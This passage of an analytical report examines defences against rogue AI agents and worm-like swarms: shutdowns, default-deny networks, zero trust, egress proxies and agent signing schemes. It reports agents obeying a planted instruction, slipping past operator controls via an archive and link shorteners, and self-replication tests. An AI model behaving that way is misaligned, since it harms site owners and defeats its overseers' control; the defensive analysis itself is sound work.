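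Both operations worked because the infected machines took commands from a central server. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm has no such server. Its copies share the work, and surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines. Defenders would have to find each copy separately, or at least enough of the copies with GPUs to leave the rest without a model.

A copy of an AI model is easier to spot than Conficker was. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps expensive hardware busy. Legitimate AI work looks much the same, so cloud companies would need to know what their customers normally do to tell the two apart. Removal can be fast when someone has the power to disconnect a machine. In a small trial, Çetin and colleagues (2019) found that 92% of customers with Mirai-infected devices removed the malware within two weeks after their internet provider cut them off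 and showed them instructions.

Governments could go further and shut down parts of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined this and two other last resorts: destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He concluded that the existing options might well fail and some could do enormous harm. The internet has no central switch, so a global shutdown would need many governments and network operators to act together quickly against an AI that might be trying to stop them.

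Shutting down one country's internet is much easier if a few companies control its connections. In January 2011 the Egyptian government took nearly all of the country's networks offline within about an hour and kept them off for five days. A shutdown can stop a worm from crossing a border, but copies already inside can keep spreading on local networks. It also keeps out patches and instructions, as many sites discovered when they disconnected themselves in 1988. A shutdown is useful mainly for gaining a few days, and only if people can clean machines without the internet.

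### What would settle the matter

A lasting takeover by September 2027 looks unlikely, mainly because a swarm would have to keep control of many GPUs while their owners searched for it. A short outbreak that does tens of billions of dollars in damage seems much more plausible, since it needs neither the best models nor agents that survive for long.

Better measurements could change that judgement in either direction. The most useful test would repeat the worm experiment with current models on a network where most machines are patched and a security team is trying to remove the worm. Researchers could then estimate *K* and *r* together under realistic conditions. If the worm kept growing, Amodei's forecast would be much easier to believe.

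Researchers could also scan the internet to estimate how many reachable machines have a suitable GPU and a known weakness, without breaking into any of them. Cloud companies could hide harmless copies of a model in their own data centres and measure how long their staff take to find them. If staff found the copies within hours, a swarm would struggle to survive there, but if the search took weeks, the result would support Aguirre's concern.

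None of this would show whether agents are likely to try. Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that no agent spontaneously tried to copy itself. If an agent tried to copy itself during ordinary work, without being asked to hack or replicate, that would be strong evidence for the part of Amodei's forecast that measurements of speed and hardware can't test.

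## Could machines refuse strangers by default?

Default deny is a rule that refuses all contact except what the owner has explicitly allowed. It protects a server from strangers even if the server has an unpatched or undiscovered flaw, because they can't send it anything. It also slows worms, because an infected machine finds fewer victims, which lowers *K*, the worm's growth rate.

Most machines would lose little by refusing strangers by default. Phones and laptops start their own connections, and home routers and the Windows firewall already block unsolicited ones. But the network still carries a stranger's packets to the router, so a flood of them can use up a household's bandwidth, and a machine without a firewall has no protection.

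### A network that starts closed

Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues (2005), in *Off by Default!*, proposed moving the rule into the network itself. Routers would drop every packet unless its destination had asked for such packets. A shop's web server would come online as follows:

1. The server tells the nearest router what traffic it wants. It can open a port to everyone or only to listed addresses, and it can shut out particular addresses during an attack.
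2. The router passes this declaration to neighbouring networks, which store it alongside their routes.
3. When a packet for the shop arrives, a router checks the declaration and drops the packet if nothing allows it.
4. The server repeats its declaration regularly. If it stops, the permission expires.

A laptop wouldn't have to declare anything, because its outgoing packets would record the path they took and replies could return along it. A machine also wouldn't become reachable just because a program on it was listening for connections. This would have protected the office computers that Code Red infected through web servers their users didn't know were running.

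Routers can't store exact declarations for the whole internet, so they would merge and compress them. Some unwanted packets would therefore travel further before a router with more precise information dropped them. Ballani and colleagues simulated an internet on which 9 million of 600 million machines wanted uninvited traffic. Even under their more cautious assumptions, core routers dropped over 80% of the unwanted packets. The extra memory would have cost about 50 cents per router card at 2005 prices, and a server that opened a port would have become reachable in about 36 seconds. They called this only an initial check, but it suggests equipment cost was not the main obstacle.

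The design helps the shop much less than it helps the laptop, because the shop has to open its web port to everyone. Ballani and colleagues concede that a public server often can't tell an attack from legitimate traffic.

### Permission to send

Another group of designs tries to protect public servers from floods of traffic by giving the servers control over each sender. *Preventing Internet Denial-of-Service with Capabilities* (Anderson, Roscoe and Wetherall, 2003) proposed that senders obtain a token, called a capability, before sending anything else.

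They were partly trying to keep the internet open. They had helped run PlanetLab, a worldwide testbed for new network services. One PlanetLab project sent a few harmless packets to machines in networks across the internet. Only one organisation in 10,000 complained, through an automated email, but a tenth of PlanetLab's sites immediately disconnected their machines. Administrators keep their alarm rules secret, so the inventor of a new service can't know what will trigger them. With explicit permission, the inventor would at least know what traffic was allowed.

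The scheme works like this:

1. The sender asks for permission through a chain of request servers, which pass the request to the receiver.
2. If the receiver agrees, it computes a chain of numbers, each the hash of the one before, and returns the last. That number is the token. It might allow 50 packets in the next 10 seconds.
3. Checkpoints along the path keep a copy of the token as it goes by.
4. The sender attaches the token to every packet. The checkpoints discard packets whose token is missing, expired or used up.
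5. To let the sender continue, the receiver releases the previous number in the chain. A checkpoint hashes it and accepts it as the new token if the result matches the number on file.

To withdraw permission, a receiver stops releasing numbers, and the checkpoints cut the sender off within seconds. *TVA*, by Yang, Wetherall and Anderson, simplified the exchange by putting the request in the first packet of the ordinary handshake and the token in the reply.

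The first request is the weak point, since it comes from a stranger who has no token yet. In 2005 Katerina Argyraki and David Cheriton pointed out that attackers could flood the channel for these requests instead, and that several thousand machines could saturate it for a typical service. They added that any mechanism able to protect the requests could protect all traffic, which would make the tokens pointless.

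In *Portcullis*, Parno, Wendlandt and colleagues replied that protecting requests is easier than protecting ordinary traffic, because only one request has to get through. If the network loses half of all packets, a normal download becomes unusable, but a request still succeeds after two attempts on average. So the network only has to give each honest sender a fair chance of getting a request through.

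TVA tried to do this by limiting requests to 5% of each link's capacity and queueing them by the path they had taken, so that a flood would mostly delay requests from the same direction. Parno and colleagues found in simulations that this wasn't enough. Their system, Portcullis, uses puzzles like those in Hashcash. Routers give priority to requests whose senders have solved harder puzzles, so a sender who doesn't get through can solve a harder one and try again.

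A rough calculation gives the wait for honest users. Suppose a site has a one-gigabit link and reserves 5% of it for 250-byte requests, enough for 25,000 a second. If 10,000 hijacked PCs solve puzzles continuously, an honest PC gets a request through about every 0.4 seconds. A phone, which Parno and colleagues found to be up to 38 times slower, needs about 15 seconds. If the attackers were instead the two million devices of the Kimwolf botnet, each about as fast as a phone, the honest phone would need about 80 seconds.

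Those delays are annoying but bearable, so the reply to Argyraki and Cheriton largely succeeds. Puzzles suit this problem better than they suit spam because one solution covers a whole conversation and the sender has to solve a hard puzzle only during an attack.

However, tokens do very little to prevent break-ins. Yang and colleagues suggest that a public server could at first grant every request and later cut off senders who misbehave. Under that policy, the agent that tried an SQL injection on the US education department's site would have received a token and sent its single malicious query before the server had any reason to cut it off.

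Neither design came into general use. Both require networks to install equipment that mostly protects other people's servers, so networks have little incentive to adopt them. The same problem held back filtering of false source addresses. Website owners instead hired companies such as Cloudflare that have enough capacity to absorb a flood of traffic. *20 Years of DDoS* (2019) called for more basic research and judged that defences were still falling behind attacks.

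### One employee's request

Organisations have had more success refusing strangers access to their own systems, which doesn't require changes to anyone else's routers. They used to put a firewall around the office network and trust whatever was inside. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that an intruder who gets past such a firewall can reach the company's internal systems fairly easily.

Google, where Ward worked, began replacing this arrangement after a 2009 intrusion known as Operation Aurora, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google's new system treats the office network as no more trustworthy than a café's Wi-Fi. This approach is called zero trust, and the US standards agency NIST published the usual reference for it, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), in 2020.

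Suppose a Google employee in a hotel opens an internal billing system. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, and Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe what happens:

1. The browser connects to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the billing system. The laptop proves that it holds the private key for its own certificate, so the proxy knows which device is calling.
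2. The employee logs in, so the proxy also knows who is calling.
3. The proxy consults a central rules engine. An inventory of all the company's devices has already given the laptop a trust level. An encrypted laptop with the latest patches can get a high one, a laptop that lacks a critical patch may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop reaches nothing.
4. The engine applies the company-wide rules and then the billing system's own, such as which groups of staff may use it.
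5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes the employee's login credential and forwards the request over an encrypted channel. The billing system can verify that it came from the proxy.
6. The billing system may apply finer rules, for example that this employee can read invoices but not change them. The proxy records the request in a log.

The same checks apply to later requests, so a laptop can lose access as soon as it becomes untrustworthy. When someone found a dangerous flaw in plug-ins that came with Chrome, Google's staff added a rule that sent every outdated browser to a page with update instructions. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes, whereas owners often take weeks to install a patch. Blocking a device is easier than fixing it, and it limits the risk until the device is fixed.

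Anyone on the internet can still send packets to Google's proxy, but strangers can't reach the applications behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 40 internal applications and each has a 5% chance per year of a serious flaw that strangers could exploit before logging in. If all 40 are exposed, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87%. If only an equally reliable proxy is exposed, the chance is 5%.

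Private overlay networks, which run encrypted connections on top of the ordinary internet, try to hide the applications more thoroughly. In a common arrangement, the billing server opens no port to outsiders. The server and the employee's laptop each make an outgoing connection to a relay, which joins the two only after both have proved with cryptographic keys that the rules allow the connection. A stranger who scans the billing server's address gets no answer. The relays must still accept connections, so they need the same care as Google's proxy.

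Companies that sell overlays now promote them as protection against AI. Global Nerdy's *Notes from Philip Griffith's talk*, written by an employee of the overlay company NetFoundry, argues that connecting first and authenticating second, as the internet does now, no longer works because attackers with AI can exploit a new flaw within hours. The argument is fair for internal services, and the author accepts that a public web server has to be different.

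His main example is less convincing. Attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call AI models, and stole passwords and keys from machines that ran it. The author says this wouldn't have happened if the attackers had been unable to reach those machines. But by his own account, the code arrived through the library's supply chain, so the victims had installed it themselves. Hiding the machines from strangers wouldn't have prevented that, though limits on where the machines could send data might have stopped the code from sending the passwords and keys to the attackers.

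### What would it have stopped?

The incidents of 2026 give a mixed picture of how much default deny can do:

| Target | Way in | Would refusing strangers have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Reused passwords on exposed management pages | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Sites with the PHP2Shell flaws | Requests from strangers | Yes for internal sites, no for public ones |
| Hugging Face | Leaked credentials, then unknown flaws | Perhaps with the later steps |
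| ConnectWise customers | Stolen credentials of a trusted service | No |
| Cline | An instruction in a public problem report | No |

Incident reports suggest that the first two kinds of attack are common, but not a majority. In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 20% of breaches, using stolen credentials in 22%, and phishing in 16%. Default deny helps most against exploited flaws. It also helps against stolen credentials if logging in requires a registered device as well as a password.

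There is some direct evidence that exposure matters. Coalition, which insures businesses against cyberattacks, reported that customers with remote desktop (a service for controlling a computer from elsewhere) open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely as others to make a claim in 2023. Businesses that leave such a service open are probably careless in other ways too, so closing it wouldn't remove all the extra risk.

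Many exposed services have no reason to accept connections from strangers. The 175,000 computers that allowed anyone to use an AI model without logging in are one example, since hardly any of their owners can have meant to offer free computing. A firewall's management page is another. Blocking strangers from these services would hardly make the internet less open, so they are the obvious place to start.

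### Public doors and trusted friends

An online shop can't ask customers to register their laptops before they look at its prices. Newspapers want to reach readers they don't know, and a benefits office may have a legal duty to serve people who don't have an account. These organisations can hide their databases and staff systems, but their public pages have to accept connections from strangers, so the code behind those pages has to be secure.

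An overlay would still have let in the ConnectWise intruders if they had also stolen the key of a trusted partner, the backup service. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a stolen key. A backup service needs to read a lot of data, but it rarely needs to create new administrators, and it normally connects from a few known machines.

Permissions between internal machines matter just as much. A worm on a hospital laptop that can contact 5,000 other machines has 5,000 possible targets. If the laptop can contact only the five services its user needs, the worm has to break into one of those before it can reach anything else. Limiting these permissions is one of the more useful things zero trust can do against a swarm, because the limits still work after the first machine is infected.

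The gateway also becomes the most valuable target. In the calculation above, a single proxy cut the yearly risk from 87% to 5%, but a flaw in it may expose all 40 applications at once, and thousands of companies may have bought the same product. In Verizon's report, 22% of break-ins through software flaws came through VPNs and other equipment at the network's edge, up from 3% a year earlier. In January 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect VPN gateways made by Ivanti because attackers were exploiting flaws in them. Attackers got into two of CISA's own systems through Ivanti products that winter.

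A gateway is still better than 40 exposed applications, as long as it isn't the only check. Google's applications can apply their own rules to requests that the proxy has approved. With an old-fashioned VPN, someone who breaks the gateway often finds a network of machines that trust each other.

Smaller organisations will find Google's version hard to copy. Its device inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Osborn and colleagues report that typing errors made when new equipment arrived could lock employees out. They also report that as exceptions accumulated, it became harder to explain why the system had refused someone, and that they found services still running that the company had supposedly shut down.

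A dentist's office with eight staff has fewer devices but nobody assigned to keep a list of them. It will do better to rent its booking and records software from a company that handles logins and requires a second factor. That company then becomes both the trusted partner and the gateway, so the office and thousands of others depend on its competence.

### Keeping agents in

Default deny can also limit what an agent can contact. Suppose a small firm's bookkeeping agent runs on a machine whose only route to the internet is a proxy. The proxy allows connections to the bank, the tax office and the accounting service, and refuses all others. If a malicious invoice contains instructions to send the firm's passwords to a criminal's server, the proxy blocks the connection even if the agent follows them.

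Operators have more reason to limit which machines their agents can contact than to adopt most other measures that protect strangers. They pay for the limits but also benefit, because a hijacked agent can't easily send the firm's secrets away. The benefit starts immediately and doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The limits do nothing about criminals, who won't restrict their own agents.

An allowed site can give an agent a way around the list. The agents that attacked government sites through a Portuguese web archive could in effect contact much of the web because they were allowed to use the archive. Link-shortening services helped Anthropic's agents in a similar way. Operators therefore have to consider what each allowed site lets an agent do, as well as whether the site is respectable.

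Research agents are harder to confine than bookkeeping agents because they need pages that nobody can list in advance. The operator might let such an agent read pages but not submit forms. That wouldn't have stopped the SQL injection, which can travel inside an ordinary page request. A stricter rule would let the agent open only links it has found on other pages, not addresses it has composed itself. This would block many injections, but it would also stop the agent from using a statistics site's search function, which was the legitimate part of its work in June.

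These barriers can also fail, as they did in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tests. An agent that is good at finding flaws can look for them in the proxy too. The safest arrangement is to give a test machine no physical connection to the outside, though that is practical only for work that doesn't need one.

### Networks without the internet

In October 2026, amid alarm over the PHP flaws, some people called for isolated local networks with no route to the internet. The idea makes most sense for equipment that nobody can patch. A hospital could put an old scanner, the computer that operates it and a store for its images on their own network. An attacker elsewhere would then have no way to exploit the scanner's flaws, even if they knew about them.

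Isolating machines creates problems that grow with time. The manufacturer can no longer diagnose faults remotely, and a specialist in another city can't look at a scan. Staff still have to move files in and out, so they carry them on USB sticks. More than fifteen years ago, the Stuxnet worm spread this way to the isolated computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. A worm that gets in may reach machines that nobody has updated because everyone thought they were out of reach.

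A less drastic option is for the hospital to stay connected but prepare to work offline. It would test whether it can admit patients, read scans and dispense drugs for several days without a connection. Staff could then disconnect during an outbreak without closing the wards, and reconnect afterwards to download patches.

Isolated networks also tend to get reconnected. An engineer plugs in a mobile modem to save a trip, or somebody connects a television box that relays strangers' traffic, as Kimwolf's victims did. The hospital should therefore test the isolation from inside. For example, a computer on the scanner's network could try to reach an outside server every night and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

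## Would it help if agents had to identify themselves?

A public website has to accept connections from strangers, but it could ask visiting agents to prove which operator they belong to. Such agent identification would help sites manage agents from honest operators and could help victims find the operator of an agent that strayed from its instructions. It would do much less against attackers, who can stay unidentified or use a name they plan to abandon.

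### Why a name or an address isn't enough

Most automated visitors already give a name. A web request normally includes a line called User-Agent, in which the program describes itself, but the program can write anything there. The "oai" tag on requests to the US education department's site suggested that they came from OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. An honest agent that works through an ordinary browser may also identify itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

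Some operators publish the IP addresses that their agents use. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why this is weak evidence of who runs an agent. Many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company and the operator both list the same addresses, and little ties either list to whoever is renting the machine today. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A separate password for each site would be better proof, but an agent that visits sites across the whole web would need millions.

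### One signed request

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, propose a scheme called Web Bot Auth. It applies HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard from 2024 for signing web requests. Suppose a company with the domain helper.example runs an agent that looks up train times at trains.example:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed place on helper.example.
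2. The agent adds three header lines to its request. One says where to find the public key. Another lists what the signature covers, when the agent made it and when it expires. The third holds the signature, which the agent computes with the private key.
3. The train site fetches the key file over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks the expiry time and that the signature covers its own domain name.
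5. If everything matches, the site applies its own policy to helper.example. It might admit the request, limit the company to 1,000 requests an hour, or refuse it.

DKIM does much the same for email.

The signature doesn't have to cover the page the agent wants or the contents of a form it submits. Anyone who copies a signature that covers only the site's domain can attach it to other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), a guide on the marketing news site PPC Land.

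A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published on helper.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it is asking. If helper.example belongs to a shell company, the train site can verify that the request is tied to that domain but still may not be able to find the person behind it.

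Sometimes a site can't check a signature, perhaps because helper.example is offline. In an earlier version of the draft, Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as neither genuine nor forged, and to rely on their other signals for managing bots.

### A standard in progress

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. On 23 October, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, announced a working group in *WG Action* (2025). The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, called for finished specifications by April 2026. The standard is well behind schedule, since the group adopted its first version of the draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's record.

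Some companies already sign agents' requests or check the signatures. Rijo reports that Cloudflare checks them across its network, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and agents on one of Amazon's cloud services sign their requests. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same signing method. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Meta quietly began signing around 12 October, but few of its agent's requests were signed by the end of the month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed.

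### Whose errand is it?

One operator may run agents for millions of people, so a site learns little about a particular visit from the operator's name. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for single instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. Each identifier would link to information about that instance, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. An investigator could use it to find out whom to question after an incident. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most worthwhile where an AI system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

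An agent may also need to show what its user has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the technology behind "log in with" buttons for this purpose. In this design, one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the permissions the user has given the agent. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to $80 on a train ticket. If the agent tries to buy a $300 ticket, the train site can refuse, even though the agent has identified itself correctly.

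Park and Siddique (2026) point out in *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* that an agent's operator, the person who delegated the task and the program that holds the key may all be different. These roles are easy to confuse, and a program may hold the key without having the person's permission. They would also require an agent to get explicit permission before passing a task to another agent.

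Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. If a customer's agent works through a remote browser run by another company, the agent and the browser can both sign the request. The signatures then show that the browser forwarded a request from the agent, but not that the customer agreed to it.

Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare announced a coalition on 5 November to take delegation to the standards bodies, but did not name its members. Meanwhile, Cloudflare's customers can use a code called a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, which is a practical improvement on blocking a shared IP address.

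### Attackers can decline to sign

The central objection to agent identification is that the people it is meant to catch won't take part:

| | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | An agent whose operator wants sites to recognise it | Nearly everyone using a browser, small operators who haven't adopted signing, and people who want to stay anonymous |
| **Hostile** | An attacker with a new domain or a stolen key | Most attackers |

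A site that refuses unsigned requests shuts out ordinary people along with attackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a site receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 60,000 come from people, 39,000 from honest agents and 1,000 from attackers. Before anyone signs, 1% of requests are hostile. If all the honest agents sign but people and attackers don't, the hostile share of unsigned requests is still only 1.6%, or 1,000 of 61,000, and the other 60,000 come from people.

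A missing signature is therefore very weak evidence against a visitor. Meunier and Major go slightly further and write that a site's operator learns nothing from it. The working group's charter rules out work on detecting bots that don't take part.

If enough sites demanded signatures, attackers could sign too. Web Bot Auth ties an agent to a domain, and a new domain costs around $10. In the earlier example of the dentist's server, buying a new domain for every attempt would cut the attacker's average profit from $18 to $8, but one domain would probably last for many attempts.

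*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper system, in which agents create their own identifiers and record them on a blockchain, with no central registry. In the paper's tests, the blockchain fees stayed below a dollar. Fees that low make it easy for a student to register an honest agent, but also for a criminal to register a new identity every hour. A registry could require a large deposit or a long record of good behaviour, but the student would then struggle to get in, much as new mail servers struggle to get their mail accepted.

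### What sites gain from signatures

The strongest reply is that sites can use signatures to treat known agents better without treating anyone else worse. In the example with 100,000 requests, the site could give the 39,000 signed ones lighter checks and concentrate on the other 61,000. It could also set a separate limit for each operator, which would still apply when the operator moved to new addresses. If an operator behaved well for a year, the site would have some reason to trust its next request.

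Operators can also withdraw a stolen key by replacing it with a new one in their key file. Sites will still recognise the operator because they identify it by the file's web address, not the key. But Web Bot Auth has no way to alert sites to the theft, so each site keeps accepting the old key until its copy of the file expires, which takes up to 24 hours in Meunier and Major's sample file. At the peak speed of the ConnectWise attack, a thief's agents could try about four million logins in that time. Short expiry times on signatures don't solve this, because a thief with the key can keep signing new requests.

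A site that hears about the theft can block the operator immediately, and Cloudflare could do so for many sites at once. This is much easier than finding every address the thief might use, though it also blocks the operator's legitimate agents.

### Making operators answer

Identification could also make it easier to hold operators liable. After Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Signatures on the agents' requests could have pointed to OpenAI on the first day.

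But the agents in that case had already got around OpenAI's controls. An operator would normally sign requests at an approved gateway, where it can keep the private key away from the agent. If an agent finds another way onto the internet, its requests won't be signed. Signatures are therefore most likely to be missing when an agent has escaped, which is when a victim most needs them. They would be more useful for agents that stray while working through the operator's usual systems.

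Once a victim has found the operator, existing law offers some help. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. An EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

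In the Institute for Security and Technology white paper *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) still see gaps because contract law, product liability and the law on acting for others were not written with autonomous agents in mind. If an agent damages a stranger's server, one company may have trained the model, a second may have run the agent, and a customer may have set the task in vague terms. Tang and Saadé recommend records that let investigators trace an agent's identity and permissions across systems, and permissions that can change or end as the agent's behaviour changes.

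The EU's AI Act requires companies to let people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has required some bots that sell things or try to influence votes to disclose that they are bots. Neither law makes an agent tell a web server who operates it, and no major jurisdiction seems to have adopted such a rule.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser passed itself off as ordinary Chrome. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permission and doesn't need to identify itself. If courts side with companies like Amazon, large sites could require identification in their terms of use, without a new law.

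Liability may also discourage operators from signing requests voluntarily, since a victim can use a signed request as evidence against them. Lawmakers could offset this by increasing the penalties for operators who conceal their agents. Higher penalties would deter companies with assets and a reputation to protect, but they would have little effect on criminals abroad.

### A correct name and a harmful request

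An honest operator's agent can still do damage even if it identifies itself. The agent that obeyed the hidden instruction at Cline belonged to Cline's own developers, so its signature would have been valid. A signature on the SQL injection at the education department's site would also have been valid. Reyzelman (2026) warns in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing whose agent is asking for access isn't enough to decide whether to let it in.

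Agents could also state their purpose. Web Bot Auth lets an agent include and sign such a statement, but the signature proves only that the agent made it. Park and Siddique say that sites should never treat a declared purpose as permission. Similarly, Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can prove its identity to another agent and still lie about what it can do.

Sites therefore need limits on what any visitor can do. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that they check the operator's signature and the customer's permission, then restrict the action itself. A bank might cap the amount an agent can transfer, or ask the customer to confirm an unusual payment. These limits also apply to agents that never identify themselves, which matters because some agents work in the customer's own logged-in browser, where a site may be unable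 to tell them from the customer.

One anecdote suggests that some sites currently give AI agents little reason to identify themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender claimed to be an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade it to pretend to be human if anyone sincerely asked. According to the sender, captchas, blocked addresses and minimum account ages had always stopped it before any identity check could in its first twenty hours. The sender wrote that "there is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled" and that declaring itself an AI had made no difference.

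Schneier called the emails he had received "vaguely coherent", and one unverified story can't show how most sites behave. But the incentive it describes is plausible, because a bot gains nothing by declaring itself to a site that blocks declared and undeclared bots alike. Web Bot Auth could give bots a way to identify themselves, at least on sites that check signatures.

### Addresses that prove themselves

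Web Bot Auth covers only web requests. An older and much more ambitious plan would have put identification into every packet. *Accountable Internet Protocol* (Andersen, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2008) proposed replacing IP addresses with addresses derived from cryptographic keys. The first part of an address would be a hash of the network's public key, and the second a hash of the machine's public key. A machine could then prove that an address was its own without relying on an outside authority.

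When a router received a packet from an unfamiliar source address, it could challenge the sender to sign a reply with the matching private key. A machine that had forged the address couldn't sign it, and the router would drop its packets. This would have ended attacks in which criminals send requests to name servers using a victim's address.

The proposal also gave victims a way to stop a flood. The victim would send the attacking machine a signed request to stop, along with the hash of a recent packet from that machine. The machine's network card would check that it had sent the packet, then block further traffic to the victim for a while. The proposal required a card that malicious software on the machine couldn't alter.

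That would work well on a hijacked computer if its owner had bought a suitable card and wanted the attack to stop, but an attacker with their own hardware could use a different card. A machine could also create new keys, and therefore new addresses, so networks would have had to limit how many each customer could make.

"Accountable" has a narrow meaning here. The addresses identify machines, but a victim wants to know who was controlling them. David Clark, who had earlier described the goals of the internet's designers, addressed this problem with the security scholar Susan Landau in *Untangling Attribution* (2011). They were responding to calls, including one from former US National Security Agency director Mike McConnell, to redesign the internet so that investigators could trace attacks more easily.

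Clark and Landau argued that such a redesign would not solve the hardest cases, because serious attackers work through other people's machines. Suppose a criminal directs an agent through a hijacked television box in one country and a rented server in another. With self-proving addresses, the victim would know that the packets came from the rented server. Investigators would still need records from the hosting company, and then from the owner of the television box, who probably has none. If packets carried a person's name instead, the hijacked box would send them under its owner's name.

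Signing web requests doesn't solve this either. The agents that attacked the education department's site went through a web archive. They could have signed their requests to the archive, but those signatures would have covered the archive's domain and proved nothing to anyone else. The department could at most have received the archive's own signature.

Clark and Landau also argued that a network that tied every packet to a person would help repressive governments find dissidents, while skilled attackers would still hide behind hijacked machines. They thought investigators would gain more from better ways to trace attacks across several machines and countries. Microsoft attributed the ARTEX intrusions to Storm-0940 without any identification built into packets, which supports their view.

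### Would it spread?

The four questions about adoption give very different answers for voluntary signing and for a rule that refuses everyone who doesn't sign:

| | Voluntary signing | Refusing unsigned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Operators and the sites that check signatures, a little | Mostly visitors who can't or won't sign, and sites that lose them |
| Who gains? | The same operators and sites | Sites under attack, until attackers start signing |
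| Does partial adoption help? | Yes, from the first operator and the first site | No, because a site that starts early loses most of its visitors |
| Who could compel it? | Cloudflare, large shops and payment companies | Browser makers or governments |

Voluntary signing does well because the people who do the work of adopting it also benefit. Slides from an IETF meeting argue that users, agents and websites share an interest in the agent completing its task, which anti-abuse systems currently hinder. Signing would therefore probably spread among large operators even without a finished standard. Small sites have less reason to check signatures themselves, but a company such as Cloudflare can do it for them.

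The Accountable Internet Protocol would have required networks to replace their addresses and equipment, mostly to protect people outside their own networks, and nobody could have forced them all to do it.

### Who would keep the list?

Web Bot Auth doesn't need a central registry, because each operator publishes its key on its own domain. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard "card" on which operators would describe their agents' purpose and expected request rates. The office that manages the internet's technical parameters would list the card's fields, but not the agents. Park and Siddique likewise advise against a single global registry.

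A site still has to decide which of thousands of unfamiliar domains to trust, and many sites leave that to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says "signed agents" must follow the company's policy as well as sign their requests. A critic at Agent Community calls the programme "centralized and curated" and reports that operators have to apply and send enough traffic to qualify. The critic concedes that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. A new operator can publish a key without anyone's consent, but may need Cloudflare's approval before the key is much use.

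Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, worry that if sites know exactly whose bot is visiting, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block one that compares prices. They propose that operators register with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that an applicant is a real company or charge it $100. An agent would then prove to a site that an anchor had vouched for its operator, without revealing which of the anchor's customers that was.

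The site could still limit how many requests each of those customers sends, because the cryptography stops a customer from using one endorsement to collect several allowances in the same period. But the site couldn't ban a particular bot or check its past behavior. The design is at an early stage and hasn't had a thorough security review.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but no widely used system has all three. Web Bot Auth gives up the operator's anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes keep it by relying on anchors. They would like there to be few anchors, or at least few policies, so that a bot doesn't need a new credential for every site. If most sites accepted the same two or three anchors, those organisations would decide which bots could use much of the web.

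## Can people stay anonymous when agents pass for them?

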